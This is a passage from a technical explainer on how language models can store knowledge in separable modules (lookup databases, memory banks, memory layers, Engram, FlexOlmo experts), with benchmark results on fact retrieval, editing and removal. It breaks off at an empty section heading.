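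The comparison with Llama 2 7B favours LMLM, though. LMLM's training text, its database and the source that FActScore checks against are all Wikipedia, so a high score mostly shows that the output follows the module. The standard model is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same text. Even in that comparison, the researchers encouraged lookups by raising the probability of the lookup markers when LMLM wrote biographies, and they forced a lookup at the blank in T-REx.

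The T-REx gain also depends on how answers are scored. The figures above count an answer as correct if it appears within the first five words. The first version of the work, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), also reported how often the first token was correct. For the largest model, lookups raised that figure only from 34.5% to 34.6%.

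Moving facts out of the weights didn't measurably harm general language ability. On five tests of common sense and simple reasoning, the largest LMLM averaged 37.8% and its standard counterpart 37.7%. However, guessing would score 30.7%, so models this small have little general ability that the change could harm.

Not every fact needs to go into the database. Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much looking them up helped the model predict the text, then trained smaller models (176 million weights) with different shares of the facts in the database. FActScore rose from 10.1 with no facts in the database to 26.1 with the most useful half and 30.6 with all of them. The most useful half supplied almost four-fifths of the gain.

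Adding lookups increases the computation needed for training and slows generation. Training the largest LMLM took 1.7 times as much computation as training the standard model. Annotating the corpus, which happens only once, took about another 1.5 times the standard model's training computation, bringing the total to roughly three times. Generating each token took 2.2 times as long.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a 355-million-weight LMLM with a RAG system, which was OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size with four Wikipedia passages in its prompt. LMLM scored higher on FActScore (23.9 against 20.1) and PopQA (52.0 against 37.5), but much lower on T-REx (58.7 against 75.8). T-REx takes its sentences from Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia search often finds the original sentence with the blank filled in. The comparison isn't well controlled, since GPT-2 had different training data and small models make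 poor use of long prompts.

### Deleting facts from the database

If a fact exists only in the database, deleting its entry should remove it from the system. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The task is to make a model forget 5% of this material, so that it behaves like a model never trained on that 5%. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference.

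For this test, the researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B to use lookups and then deleted the relevant entries. The model passed with a p-value of 0.31, and the deletion did not reduce its performance on other material. NPO, a method that retrains the weights to avoid the unwanted answers, also passed, with a p-value of 0.14. But it scored 0.45 for general usefulness, against 0.55 for the lookup model and 0.60 for the ideal model, which never saw the deleted material. Some of the measures behind these scores treat lookup models differently, so the comparison with NPO is only approximate.

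A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. TOFU also suits the design unusually well. The authors it describes are fictional, so the model can't have learned about them earlier, and GPT-4o annotated the entire dataset. By contrast, a real fact may appear in hundreds of sentences across the training text, some of them unannotated.

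With the whole database disconnected, the largest LMLM's FActScore fell slightly below the standard model's, which suggests that its weights hold less knowledge. It still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences. Some of these are easy to guess from context, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge stays in the weights. A model needs a little knowledge to write a sensible query. For example, it makes sense to ask which club a person joined only if that person is someone like a footballer.

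### Wrong and missing lookups

One sample biography, of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, shows how lookups can go wrong. LMLM queried the year he joined his club, and the lookup returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model then generated "2013", which the lookup had not supplied. It later queried which manager had made him a regular player, received "Japan national team", and generated "Shinji Ono". In both cases the query was similar enough to a stored entry to pass the 0.6 threshold, but the returned value was the answer to a different question. A reader with the full output can spot such errors, because the query and the returned value are both plain text.

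A higher threshold would block more wrong values, but it would also return "unknown" more often, and LMLM was not trained to continue after that word. The database has 8.5 million different relation names for 9.5 million entities, which makes matching harder. The annotator evidently gave similar relations many different names. When Zhao and colleagues restricted the model to queries that exist in the database, its FActScore fell from 31.9 to 23.5.

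They also inspected 50 T-REx lookups by hand. The lookup matched exactly in 64% of cases. In 18% the sentence had too little context to form a good query, and in 10% the database had no entry. The remaining cases involved ambiguous names or several possible matches.

The triplet format limits what the database can hold. It suits birth dates and capital cities, but an explanation of why Napoleon lost at Waterloo doesn't fit into an entity, a relation and a value.

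### Queries without words

In July 2026, members of the same group published a successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It stores facts as free text instead of triplets and replaces the written query with a vector. When the model writes a marker indicating that a fact should come next, the program takes the last layer's vector at that position, finds the closest entry and inserts its text.

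The model has to learn to produce vectors that find the right entries. During training, each marked fact comes with a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", which the same model also turns into a vector. If f is the vector at the fact's marker and q is the vector of its question, training minimises

−log( exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) )

The sum runs over all questions in the current batch, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the contrast. The loss is low when f is closer to its own question than to the others. Feldman and colleagues add the same term with fact and question swapped, and combine both terms with the masked next-token loss.

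They also rebuilt LMLM with better annotations to compare the designs at the same size, about 360 million weights. FActScore was 10.0 for the standard model, 22.9 for the rebuilt LMLM and 34.2 for the new design. On T-REx, the three scored 46.3, 47.4 and 47.4. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the prompts, the judging model and the base model differed.

A version trained on more text, including web pages, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. This was level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, both much larger models.

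Most of the remaining errors come from retrieving the wrong text. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these, made no relevant lookup in 12, and misused a correct fact in one. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the author of *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers in the full set but made 63 correct ones wrong.

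Feldman and colleagues tested their annotator on the opening passages of 25 Wikipedia articles. It missed 19 of 723 facts (2.6%), and about three-quarters of its annotations were fully correct. Their Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, so at the same miss rate, several million facts would have stayed in the ordinary training text, where the model could memorise them.

Switching off the new database gave mixed results. The T-REx score fell to 27.4, well below the standard model's 46.3, as expected if the facts are no longer in the weights. But FActScore fell only to 18.7, still above the standard model's 10.0. Feldman and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps the model writes vaguer biographies, which factual precision doesn't penalise.

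They also ran a better-controlled comparison with RAG, in which both models learned from the same text:

| | TriviaQA | PopQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 86.4 |
| Lookup model | 36.9 | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| Lookup model with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 86.5 |

TriviaQA is a set of general trivia questions. RAG is still far ahead on T-REx, and lookups are still ahead on obscure topics. An operator can use both, and the combination scored highest on all three.

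### Teaching lookups to an existing model

Most operators can't train a model from scratch. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) starts with finished Qwen3 models and uses LoRA to teach them to query YAGO, a public database of 109 million facts. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from YAGO's facts, with the lookups included. As in LMLM, training computes no loss on the returned values. Each of the 99 relations has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. A tenth of the training lookups return a failure marker instead of the value, which trains the model to handle failed lookups. LMLM's training doesn't include this.

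With the smallest model (600 million weights), PopQA accuracy rose from 16.4% to 78.6%. Placing all of YAGO's facts about the entity in the prompt gave only 54.5%. On FActScore the two methods were about equal (53.0 and 53.1). Part of the PopQA gain comes from a short description of the entity that the system adds to the prompt. Without it, accuracy was 56.0%. A description of a novel may name its author, so the prompt may sometimes have already contained the answer.

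Crespin and colleagues also tested whether the output follows a changed database. They gave each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might get London's population and area. With a 4-billion-weight model, 96.1% of answers matched the altered database, compared with 87.3% when the altered facts were put in the prompt instead. The difference was largest for the most famous entities (95.6% against 77.8%), where the model's own memory is probably strongest. The main drawback is that the list of relations is fixed, so adding a new one requires more training.

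*Search From the Start* (2026) applies the idea to the open web. It adds web searches and their results to the pre-training text, more than 100 billion tokens in all. Its 400-million-weight model with search answers questions better on average than the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 without search. The operator of such a system gets up-to-date facts but no longer controls what the store contains.

### Feeding records into attention

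A database can also reach the model without any query. Cartridges showed that a set of trained keys and values can stand in for a document. Yu, Huang and Liu (2026), in *SR-KI*, compute keys and values directly from database records, so a new record needs no training of its own. For a triplet (s, r, o), a sentence encoder turns the phrase "the r of s" into a vector k, and o into a vector v. Two trained matrices then convert these to the form that an attention layer uses:

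k̃ = kW_K and ṽ = vW_V

The program places these key-value pairs in the KV cache beside the prompt's, and the model attends to the records and the prompt together. The base model, Qwen2.5 7B, stays frozen.

Attention weights add up to one, so with thousands of records the relevant one may get only a tiny weight. This happened to KBLaM, the system SR-KI builds on. Yu and colleagues first found that correct records helped most at the 25th layer. They then trained that layer with an extra loss that falls as the correct record's score rises above those of the strongest wrong ones. When answering, SR-KI keeps the 100 highest-scoring records at that layer and reuses them in every later layer.

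SR-KI ranked the correct records among its top ten 99.7% of the time with 100 records in the store, and 88.9% of the time with 40,000. Its answers declined faster, with their similarity to the reference answers falling from 0.85 to 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. KBLaM scored 0.87 with 100 records but produced useless answers with 10,000. Putting the records in the prompt as plain text scored 0.99 with 100 records, but that method can't scale to thousands. SR-KI found the correct records almost every time with 100 records, so its lower score must come mainly from reading them. A single vector probably captures what a name refers to better than how it is spelled.

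| System | How the model asks | What comes back | Largest store | When nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM (Zhao and colleagues) | Writes an entity and a relation | Text | 54.6 million triplets | Inserts "unknown" |
| Co-LMLM (Feldman and colleagues) | Produces a vector | Text | 2.2 billion entries | Answers from the weights |
| KARLA (Crespin and colleagues) | Writes an entity and picks one of 99 relations | Text with a description | 109 million facts | Inserts a failure marker, then answers from the weights |
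| SR-KI (Yu and colleagues) | Attends to the records | Vectors | 40,000 triplets | Should refuse, but often doesn't in large stores |

*AtlasKV* (2025) narrows the gap in size. It also feeds triplets into attention, but it discards irrelevant ones in stages, so it can handle graphs with a billion triplets in 20 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Attention leaves no readable record of which fact the model used. Yu and colleagues partly address this by giving each triplet a random capital letter and training the model to state the letter with its answer. The model gave the correct letter 98% of the time with 100 triplets in the store and 69% with 40,000. But with only 26 letters, about 1,500 triplets share each one in the larger store, so an auditor could not trace an answer to its source from the letter alone.

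## How do models fetch blocks of learned memory?

A bank of learned memory stores weights rather than the short, separate records in a database like LMLM's, so it isn't limited to facts that fit a record. The model loads only the part of the bank that suits the current input. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues built such banks at Apple in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), partly for devices with little fast memory but plenty of slower storage. Their base model, which they call the anchor, is always loaded and supplies language, reasoning and common knowledge, while the bank is for rarer knowledge.

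### A tree of documents

The training text contains 3.2 billion documents. An existing network turns each document into a vector, and a clustering program uses the vectors to group similar documents into 16 clusters. It then splits each cluster into 16, and repeats this until it has a tree with four levels of 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 clusters.

Every cluster can have its own block of weights. To choose blocks for a question, the program compares the question's vector with the centres of the 16 top-level clusters and picks the nearest. It then compares the vector with the 16 centres below that cluster and continues down the levels, making 64 comparisons in all. A question about the element fermium, for example, leads to cluster 8 at the first level, 130 at the second and 2,080 at the third. The program loads the blocks for those clusters, and the model answers.

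During training, the model fetches blocks for each document in the same way and uses the usual next-token loss. The gradient updates only the anchor and the fetched blocks.

A block consists of extra hidden units for the anchor's MLPs. Pouransari and colleagues' main design for an anchor of 160 million weights gives each block 256 units at the first level, 64 at the second, 16 at the third and none at the fourth.

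| Level | Clusters | Units per block | Units in the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 336 fetched | 86,016 |

The model therefore uses one unit in 256 at a time. Each unit adds 512 weights to each of three matrices in each of 35 layers, for a total of 53,760. The fetched blocks contain 18 million weights, and the whole bank contains 4.6 billion. The third level makes up about three-quarters of the bank but only 5% of the weights the model loads.

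This arrangement suits ordinary hardware because a device can keep the large, frequently used first-level blocks in fast memory and leave the rest on disk. When the conversation moves to a related subject, the device needs to swap only the finer blocks.

### Why rare facts survive

In ordinary training, every step adjusts the whole network. A fact that appears in a handful of documents moves the weights slightly, and then thousands of steps on unrelated text move the same weights in other directions. The model retains common facts because they recur in the training data, but it tends to lose rare ones.

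A third-level block changes only when the model trains on a document in its cluster, which happens for about one sequence in 4,096. Those documents also cover similar subjects, so their updates are less likely to undo one another.

Pouransari and colleagues tested this with the atomic numbers of the 118 elements, sorted by how often each element's name appears in the training text. On the fifth whose names appear least often, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time. With fetched blocks that added about 10% to its size, it was right 83% of the time.

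The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The model with blocks had trained on twice as much text, and its bank had 21 billion weights for storing facts. Some of the gain may come from this extra capacity rather than from protection against unrelated updates.

### How much the fetched blocks add

Pouransari and colleagues also trained a "generic" block, as large as the fetched blocks combined, that the model used for every question. This let them separate the effect of choosing blocks by subject from the effects of a bigger model and longer training. The scores below are averages over seven tests that require specific knowledge, such as trivia and school science.

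| Anchor's weights | Ordinary model | With generic block | With fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

For the smallest model, 4.6 of the 6.2 points gained depended on fetching the right blocks. Yue and colleagues' adapters did almost as well when picked at random, so this result is much better evidence that the modules hold knowledge about their subjects. On six tests of mainly language skills and common sense, fetched blocks beat the generic block by only 0.8 points in the smallest model and 0.1 in the largest. We would expect such small gains if the anchor holds the common knowledge.

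The order of training mattered a little. The 40.3% came from training the anchor alone first and then training it together with the blocks. Keeping the anchor frozen in the second stage gave 39.2%, and training everything together from the start gave 39.6%.

The researchers chose extra MLP units after comparing them with LoRA adapters and with learned keys and values like those in cartridges. They attached each kind to the same frozen anchor, with one block for each of the 256 second-level clusters. The MLP units scored highest at every size. Cartridges had stored particular documents better than LoRA, so the best form for a module may depend on how much text it has to cover.

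The position of the blocks matters too. In a smaller test, the model named 20.3% of atomic numbers correctly when the extra units were in the last ten layers, 14.4% when they were spread over all the layers, and 2.5% when they were in the first ten.

Pouransari and colleagues also compared the blocks with a simple form of RAG, which used the same text-matching network to find one document. With the 1.4-billion-weight model, RAG raised the score on specific knowledge from 46.9% to 49.2% when the document came from Wikipedia, but lowered it to 46.1% when it came from the training text. Fetched blocks raised the score to 52.4%. They needed 10% more computation than the plain model, while Wikipedia passages needed 70% more. However, the blocks had received extra training, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions, which makes retrieved text harder to use. A well-built RAG system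 would probably do better. Combining the two methods also helped the 410-million-weight model, which scored 41.6% with Wikipedia passages, 44.5% with blocks and 45.7% with both.

An operator can also add a bank to a finished model. The researchers did this with three open models, which they kept frozen:

| Model | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge | Atomic numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 34.3% → 38.2% | 44.2% → 44.8% | 1.7% → 49.2% |
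| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 40.6% → 44.5% | 53.9% → 52.1% | 53.4% → 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.6% → 50.5% | 58.9% → 57.6% | 96.6% → 96.6% |

Two of the three models lost a little common knowledge, perhaps because their makers had used better training text than the researchers did. Adding a bank this way takes a lot of compute, since each one was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens.

### Withholding part of the bank

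If certain blocks hold the knowledge about a subject, withholding them should make the model worse at that subject. Pouransari and colleagues tested this on the 410-million-weight model with questions about atomic numbers. When they withheld the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched the questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 20%.

This shows that the model relied on that part of the bank, but not that an operator can remove a narrow piece of knowledge. A sixteenth of this bank is about 790 million weights, nearly twice the size of the anchor, and covers about 200 million documents if the clusters are roughly equal in size. The researchers call the result preliminary and give no figures for what else the model lost.

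The fall may also overstate how much knowledge was in the blocked part. Blocking the best match can leave the model with blocks for the wrong subject, which may mislead it. A better comparison would include the anchor with the generic block, to show what the model knows without the bank. The test also doesn't show whether a little further training would bring the answers back, a question for a later section.

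Another experiment shows how hard it can be to find the right block. The researchers asked the 1.4-billion-weight model for fermium's atomic number while replacing its blocks with wrong ones, starting with the finest:

| Blocks replaced | Atomic number given | What else the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (correct) | The year of discovery and the name of a discoverer |
| Third level | 100 | A wrong atomic weight |
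| Second and third levels | 100 | That fermium is a radioactive metal |
| All three | 92 (uranium's number) | The same sentence, repeatedly |

The model kept its answer for fermium's atomic number until the first-level block changed, although one might expect a fact about such a rare element to be in the finest block. An operator who deleted only block 2,080 would have removed some details about fermium and left its atomic number. In a second example, the model's answer for the leopard's scientific name changed to "the lion" as soon as the second-level block was wrong. Different facts evidently depend on different levels, and the training does not fix in advance which level a fact will go to.

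A bank with only one level might be easier to control. The researchers tested this design by adding only fourth-level blocks to the smallest anchor model. The correct blocks raised its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 55.5% to 60.9%. Blocks from neighbouring clusters gave an average score of 55.8%, so almost all the benefit depended on using exactly the right block. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the model scored 27.1% without blocks, 29.9% with the correct ones and 28.2% with the swapped ones, so the wrong blocks kept more of the benefit. The researchers didn't repeat the atomic-number blocking test on this design.

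### Memory layers

Memory layers work on a much finer scale. They choose again for every token, and from far smaller pieces. A memory layer replaces an MLP with a large table of slots, each holding a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Training adjusts both. For each token, the layer computes a query vector q, finds the few slots whose keys match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values:

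y = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ, where the weights sᵢ are proportional to exp(kᵢ·q)

Comparing every token with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut that still finds the best matches exactly. Each key joins two half-keys, one from each of two lists, so two lists of 1,024 half-keys form 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 keys. The layer splits each token's query vector in half, compares each half with one list, and considers only combinations of the best matches. This takes 2,048 comparisons of half-length vectors instead of about a million of full-length ones.

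In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) applied this method to larger models at Meta. They replaced three MLPs in a model with 1.3 billion weights with memory layers that share one table. With a million slots, the model's TriviaQA score rose from 32.6 to 42.9, while a mixture of experts of similar total size scored 31.5. With 64 million slots, which hold 128 billion weights, the model scored 62.1. Llama 2 7B, trained with ten times as much computation, scored 64.0.

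Memory layers store facts efficiently, but they don't store one fact per slot. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, searched a model's million slots for the ones that store individual facts, such as the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*. They worded each fact in several ways and kept only the slots that the model used for every wording and for the matching question. Typically 100 to 500 slots remained, with 169 for the cat's name.

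The researchers wanted to add facts without damaging old ones, so they trained only the slots most specific to the new material. For slot i, the score is

(uses of slot i in the new text / uses of all slots in the new text) × log( (B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1) )

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and Bᵢ is the number in which slot i was active. A slot active in every batch is probably used for something general, such as grammar, and it scores zero however often the new text uses it. The logarithm is about 6.9 for a slot active in none of them.

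Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating the 500 highest-scoring slots each time. Its score on Natural Questions, which tested older knowledge, fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when they trained all the weights. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues later added memory layers to an already trained model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and chose which slots to update using a score based on KL divergence.

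This is useful for adding facts, but removing them may be harder. Training 25 slots was enough to teach the model the cat's name, but erasing those 25 might not remove a fact the model already had, since other slots also take part. The same slots may also serve other facts. Lin and colleagues didn't test removal.

### Engram

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University (January 2026) introduced Engram, a memory that the model looks up by phrase. At each token, a program takes two phrases, the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. It applies eight fixed formulas, called hashes, to each phrase. Each hash gives a row number in one of several large tables, so the program fetches 16 short vectors, which it joins into one memory vector e.

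The same phrase always fetches the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. The model therefore needs a way to ignore a bad match. It compares the memory with its current hidden state h, which reflects the wider context, and computes a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the vectors' length. After a small smoothing step, the layer adds α × W_V e to the hidden state. When the memory doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero. In the paper's examples, α was highest at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

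To test the design, Cheng and colleagues took a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion weights and replaced some of its experts with 5.7 billion weights of Engram memory. They kept the total size and the computation per token the same. The score on MMLU rose from 57.4% to 60.4%. Trivia scores improved less, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA. One of the largest gains was on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. The researchers argue that an ordinary model uses its first few layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, and that a lookup identifies the name sooner, leaving more layers for other work.

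They then ablated the memory in the trained model. The model kept 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension but only 29–44% on factual tests, with TriviaQA the worst affected. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The ablation shows that factual answers depend on Engram, but it doesn't show that all the facts are stored there. In the earlier comparison, adding the memory raised TriviaQA by about two points, yet removing it from the trained model lowered the score by 71%. The model had always trained with the memory on, so it may need the memory to recognise a name before it can retrieve facts stored in other layers.

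Engram has moved quickly into released models, partly because it slows them down very little. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a program can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the network needs them. Storing a table of 100 billion weights this way reduced speed by less than 3%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights of Engram memory and 552 billion in the rest of the network, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) also studies a Qwen model with this kind of memory.

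### Editing a memory that goes by phrase

Editing a single fact in a table indexed by phrase can be hard because the rows correspond to phrases rather than facts. The model uses the rows for "of Alex" whether a sentence is about the employer of Alex or the birthplace of Alex. A differently worded sentence about the same employer may use other rows.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, found a way to work around this. For each fact, the model first writes several differently worded prompts. The program then finds a change δ to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer to all of them. Finally, it spreads that change over the rows involved, for many facts at once, by minimising

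‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

U contains the changes uⱼ to the rows, A records which rows each prompt uses, and B contains the changes that the prompts need. The penalty λⱼ is higher for short or common phrases, because many unrelated sentences use their rows.

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar phrase memory. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of prompts with new wording. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. A simpler method that changed only the rows used by the original prompt scored 99.0% on the original prompts but only 59.1% with new wording. About half of EngramEdit's failures with new wording came from the 2% of prompts that used none of the edited rows.

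These edits override the old answer without deleting it. When the researchers switched off the edits for a fact, the model again favoured the old answer.

### Which memory can an operator name and remove?

For an operator who wants to remove a subject, the designs differ mainly in what an address refers to.

| Memory | What selects it | What one address covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical block | The subject of the whole input | A cluster of similar documents |
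| Memory-layer slot | The model's internal vector for each token | Parts of many facts |
| Engram row | The last two or three tokens | A phrase, plus any others with the same hash |

Only the hierarchical bank lets an operator identify a block by subject. The program assigns each document to its clusters before training the blocks, so the operator can list every block that a document could have changed. With memory layers, the operator has to run examples through the model to find the relevant slots. With Engram, the rows for a phrase are easy to find, but deleting those for "Alexander the Great" would also affect "Catherine the Great", because both end in the same two words. The deletion might also have little effect on a question that asks about Alexander without naming him, such as which king Aristotle taught.

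The hierarchical blocks still allow only coarse removal of knowledge. The clustering program groups documents by similarity, so a cluster may not match the subject someone wants to remove. A third-level cluster contains roughly 750,000 documents, and a first-level one about 200 million. Removal is also harder because the anchor trained alongside the blocks in the best-scoring models, so every document that changed a block also changed the anchor.

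## How can data owners add and withdraw their own modules?

A hospital or a newspaper might let its documents improve a shared model if it could keep them on its own computers and withdraw its contribution later. This isn't possible with the hierarchical bank because its anchor is jointly trained. The owner needs a module it can train alone, attached to a shared network that is never trained on the owner's data.

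### One expert per domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave a model one expert for each of eight text domains, such as court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. It replaced every MLP with eight parallel ones, and of these eight, each training document updated only the one for its domain. When new text has no domain label, the model estimates how likely the text is to belong to each domain from how well each expert has predicted it so far, and weights the experts by those probabilities.

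An operator can remove a domain by switching off its expert. In a small model, this raised average perplexity on the removed domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model retrained without that domain. But Gururangan and colleagues offer no guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain, because the shared attention layers were also trained on all eight domains.

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) copied a partly trained "seed" model, trained each copy separately on one domain, and combined the copies' predictions. Deleting a copy removes everything it learned from its domain, although the remaining copies may retain what the seed learned about that domain. Removing the relevant copy raised perplexity by 9.4 when the seed had trained on all eight domains and by 11.9 when it had trained only on Wikipedia. The main drawback is size, since every domain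 needs a complete model.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines such copies into a single mixture of experts. It keeps their MLPs as separate experts, averages their attention weights, and then trains the combined model further. This last step teaches the router which expert to use, but it requires examples from every domain in one place, so owners who can't share their data can't take part.

### How FlexOlmo trains experts apart

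FlexOlmo, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, does without the joint step. As Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe it, everyone starts from the same public model, trained only on public text. Each owner then works alone:

1. The owner copies the MLP in every layer, so that each layer has a public expert and a private expert, identical at first.
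2. The owner freezes the public expert, the attention layers and everything else that came with the public model.
3. The owner trains the private expert on its own data, together with a short list of numbers called a router vector.
4. The owner sends the private expert and its router vector to whoever assembles the final model. The documents stay where they are.

Each owner trains a private expert alongside the same frozen public expert. During training, the router mixes the two experts' outputs, so the private expert learns to work in combination with the public one. Sharing this fixed public expert makes the owners' private experts more compatible with one another, even though they are never trained together. If the owners instead trained copies of the whole model, the copies would diverge too much to merge well.

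In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router is a matrix with one row per expert, and training adjusts all the rows together. FlexOlmo builds the matrix from rows that the owners supply. To get a starting value for its row, an owner runs a sample of 1,000 documents through an existing network that turns each document into a vector, and averages the results. Training then adjusts this row while the public expert's row stays fixed. Merging means stacking the rows:

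W = [ r_pub ; r₁ ; r₂ ; … ; rₙ ]

For a token with vector x, expert i gets the score rᵢ·x + bᵢ. The layer runs the highest-scoring experts and sums their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Adding an owner means adding one row rᵢ and one expert per layer, and removing an owner means deleting them.

The negative bias bᵢ corrects a weakness of training in pairs. Each owner's router learns only to distinguish the owner's text from public text. A news publisher's row is never trained against a maths publisher's row, so it may give high scores to a lot of text that merely looks unlike the public data. FlexOlmo therefore adds bᵢ to each private expert's score, which means the original score must exceed the public expert's by a margin. During training, this confines the expert to text that closely resembles the owner's own.

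This invented example has a news expert, a maths expert and vectors of two numbers. The layer runs the two experts with the highest scores. The first token is "inflation" in a news report, with x = (2, 1). The second is a less distinctive word, with x = (1, 0.8).

| Expert | Router vector | Bias | Score for "inflation" | Score for the other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
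| News | (1.0, 0.2) | −0.3 | 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9 | 1.16 − 0.3 = 0.86 |
| Maths | (0, 1.2) | −0.3 | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.96 − 0.3 = 0.66 |

For "inflation", the layer selects the news and public experts. If their weights are proportional to exp(score), the news expert gets 0.60 and the public expert 0.40. For the less distinctive word, the public expert scores highest. Without the bias, both private experts would have scored higher (1.16 and 0.96 against 0.9), and the layer would have left out the public expert even though the word isn't specific to either private expert's field.

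If the news publisher withdraws, the program deletes the news row, and "inflation" goes to the public expert with a weight of 0.65 and the maths expert with 0.35. Nobody has to retrain anything. The real model routes every token this way in each of its 32 layers, using vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Owners can also help tune the router after merging. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones, and uses it to pick the public documents that most resemble its own. The assembler then tunes only the router rows, using these documents in place of the owners' data, along with other public text.

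### What keeping the data apart costs

Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text. They then simulated seven data owners, whose datasets were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. They trained each owner's expert on 50 billion tokens. The merged model had eight experts and 37 billion weights, and it used four experts and 20 billion weights for each token.

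| Model | Average score on 31 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 |
| Best private expert on its own (maths) | 41.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, using the best two models for each input | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 |

On its own, every private expert had a lower average score than the public model, because it got worse at subjects outside its specialty. The code expert, for example, scored 29.5 on MMLU, compared with 55.9 for the public model. The merged model scored 60.4, higher than any of its parts.

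About half of the ten-point gain over the public model comes from the maths and code tests, on which the public model scored 8.2 and 1.1. On a group of five question-answering sets that includes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the average rose by one point, from 58.8 to 59.8. So the results are much better evidence that owners can add skills than that they can add facts.

A smaller test with four experts (public, maths, code and educational text) shows which parts of the design matter:

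| Version | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Without router tuning | 46.7 |
| Also without the negative bias | 45.8 |
| Also with random starting values for the router vectors | 44.4 |
| Without coordinated training | 38.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts with all the data, same training computation | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts with all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

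Training beside the frozen public expert matters most. Without it, the average falls from 46.7 to 38.8, and the maths score falls from 51.5 to 19.3, even though the model still includes a maths expert. The bias and the starting values each add one or two points.

The last two rows estimate how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart. An ordinary mixture of experts that trains on everything at once needs about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo to get through the same data. It scores 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo with that much computation, but slightly lower when it is limited to FlexOlmo's computation and sees only half the data. An owner who can't share its data therefore loses some performance, but less than it would by staying out.

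The merged model also takes more computation to run. Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a stronger public model and compared the resulting FlexOlmo model with OLMo 2 7B, an Ai2 model trained with the same amount of computation. FlexOlmo scored 52.8 and OLMo 2 scored 49.8, but FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

### What opting out guarantees

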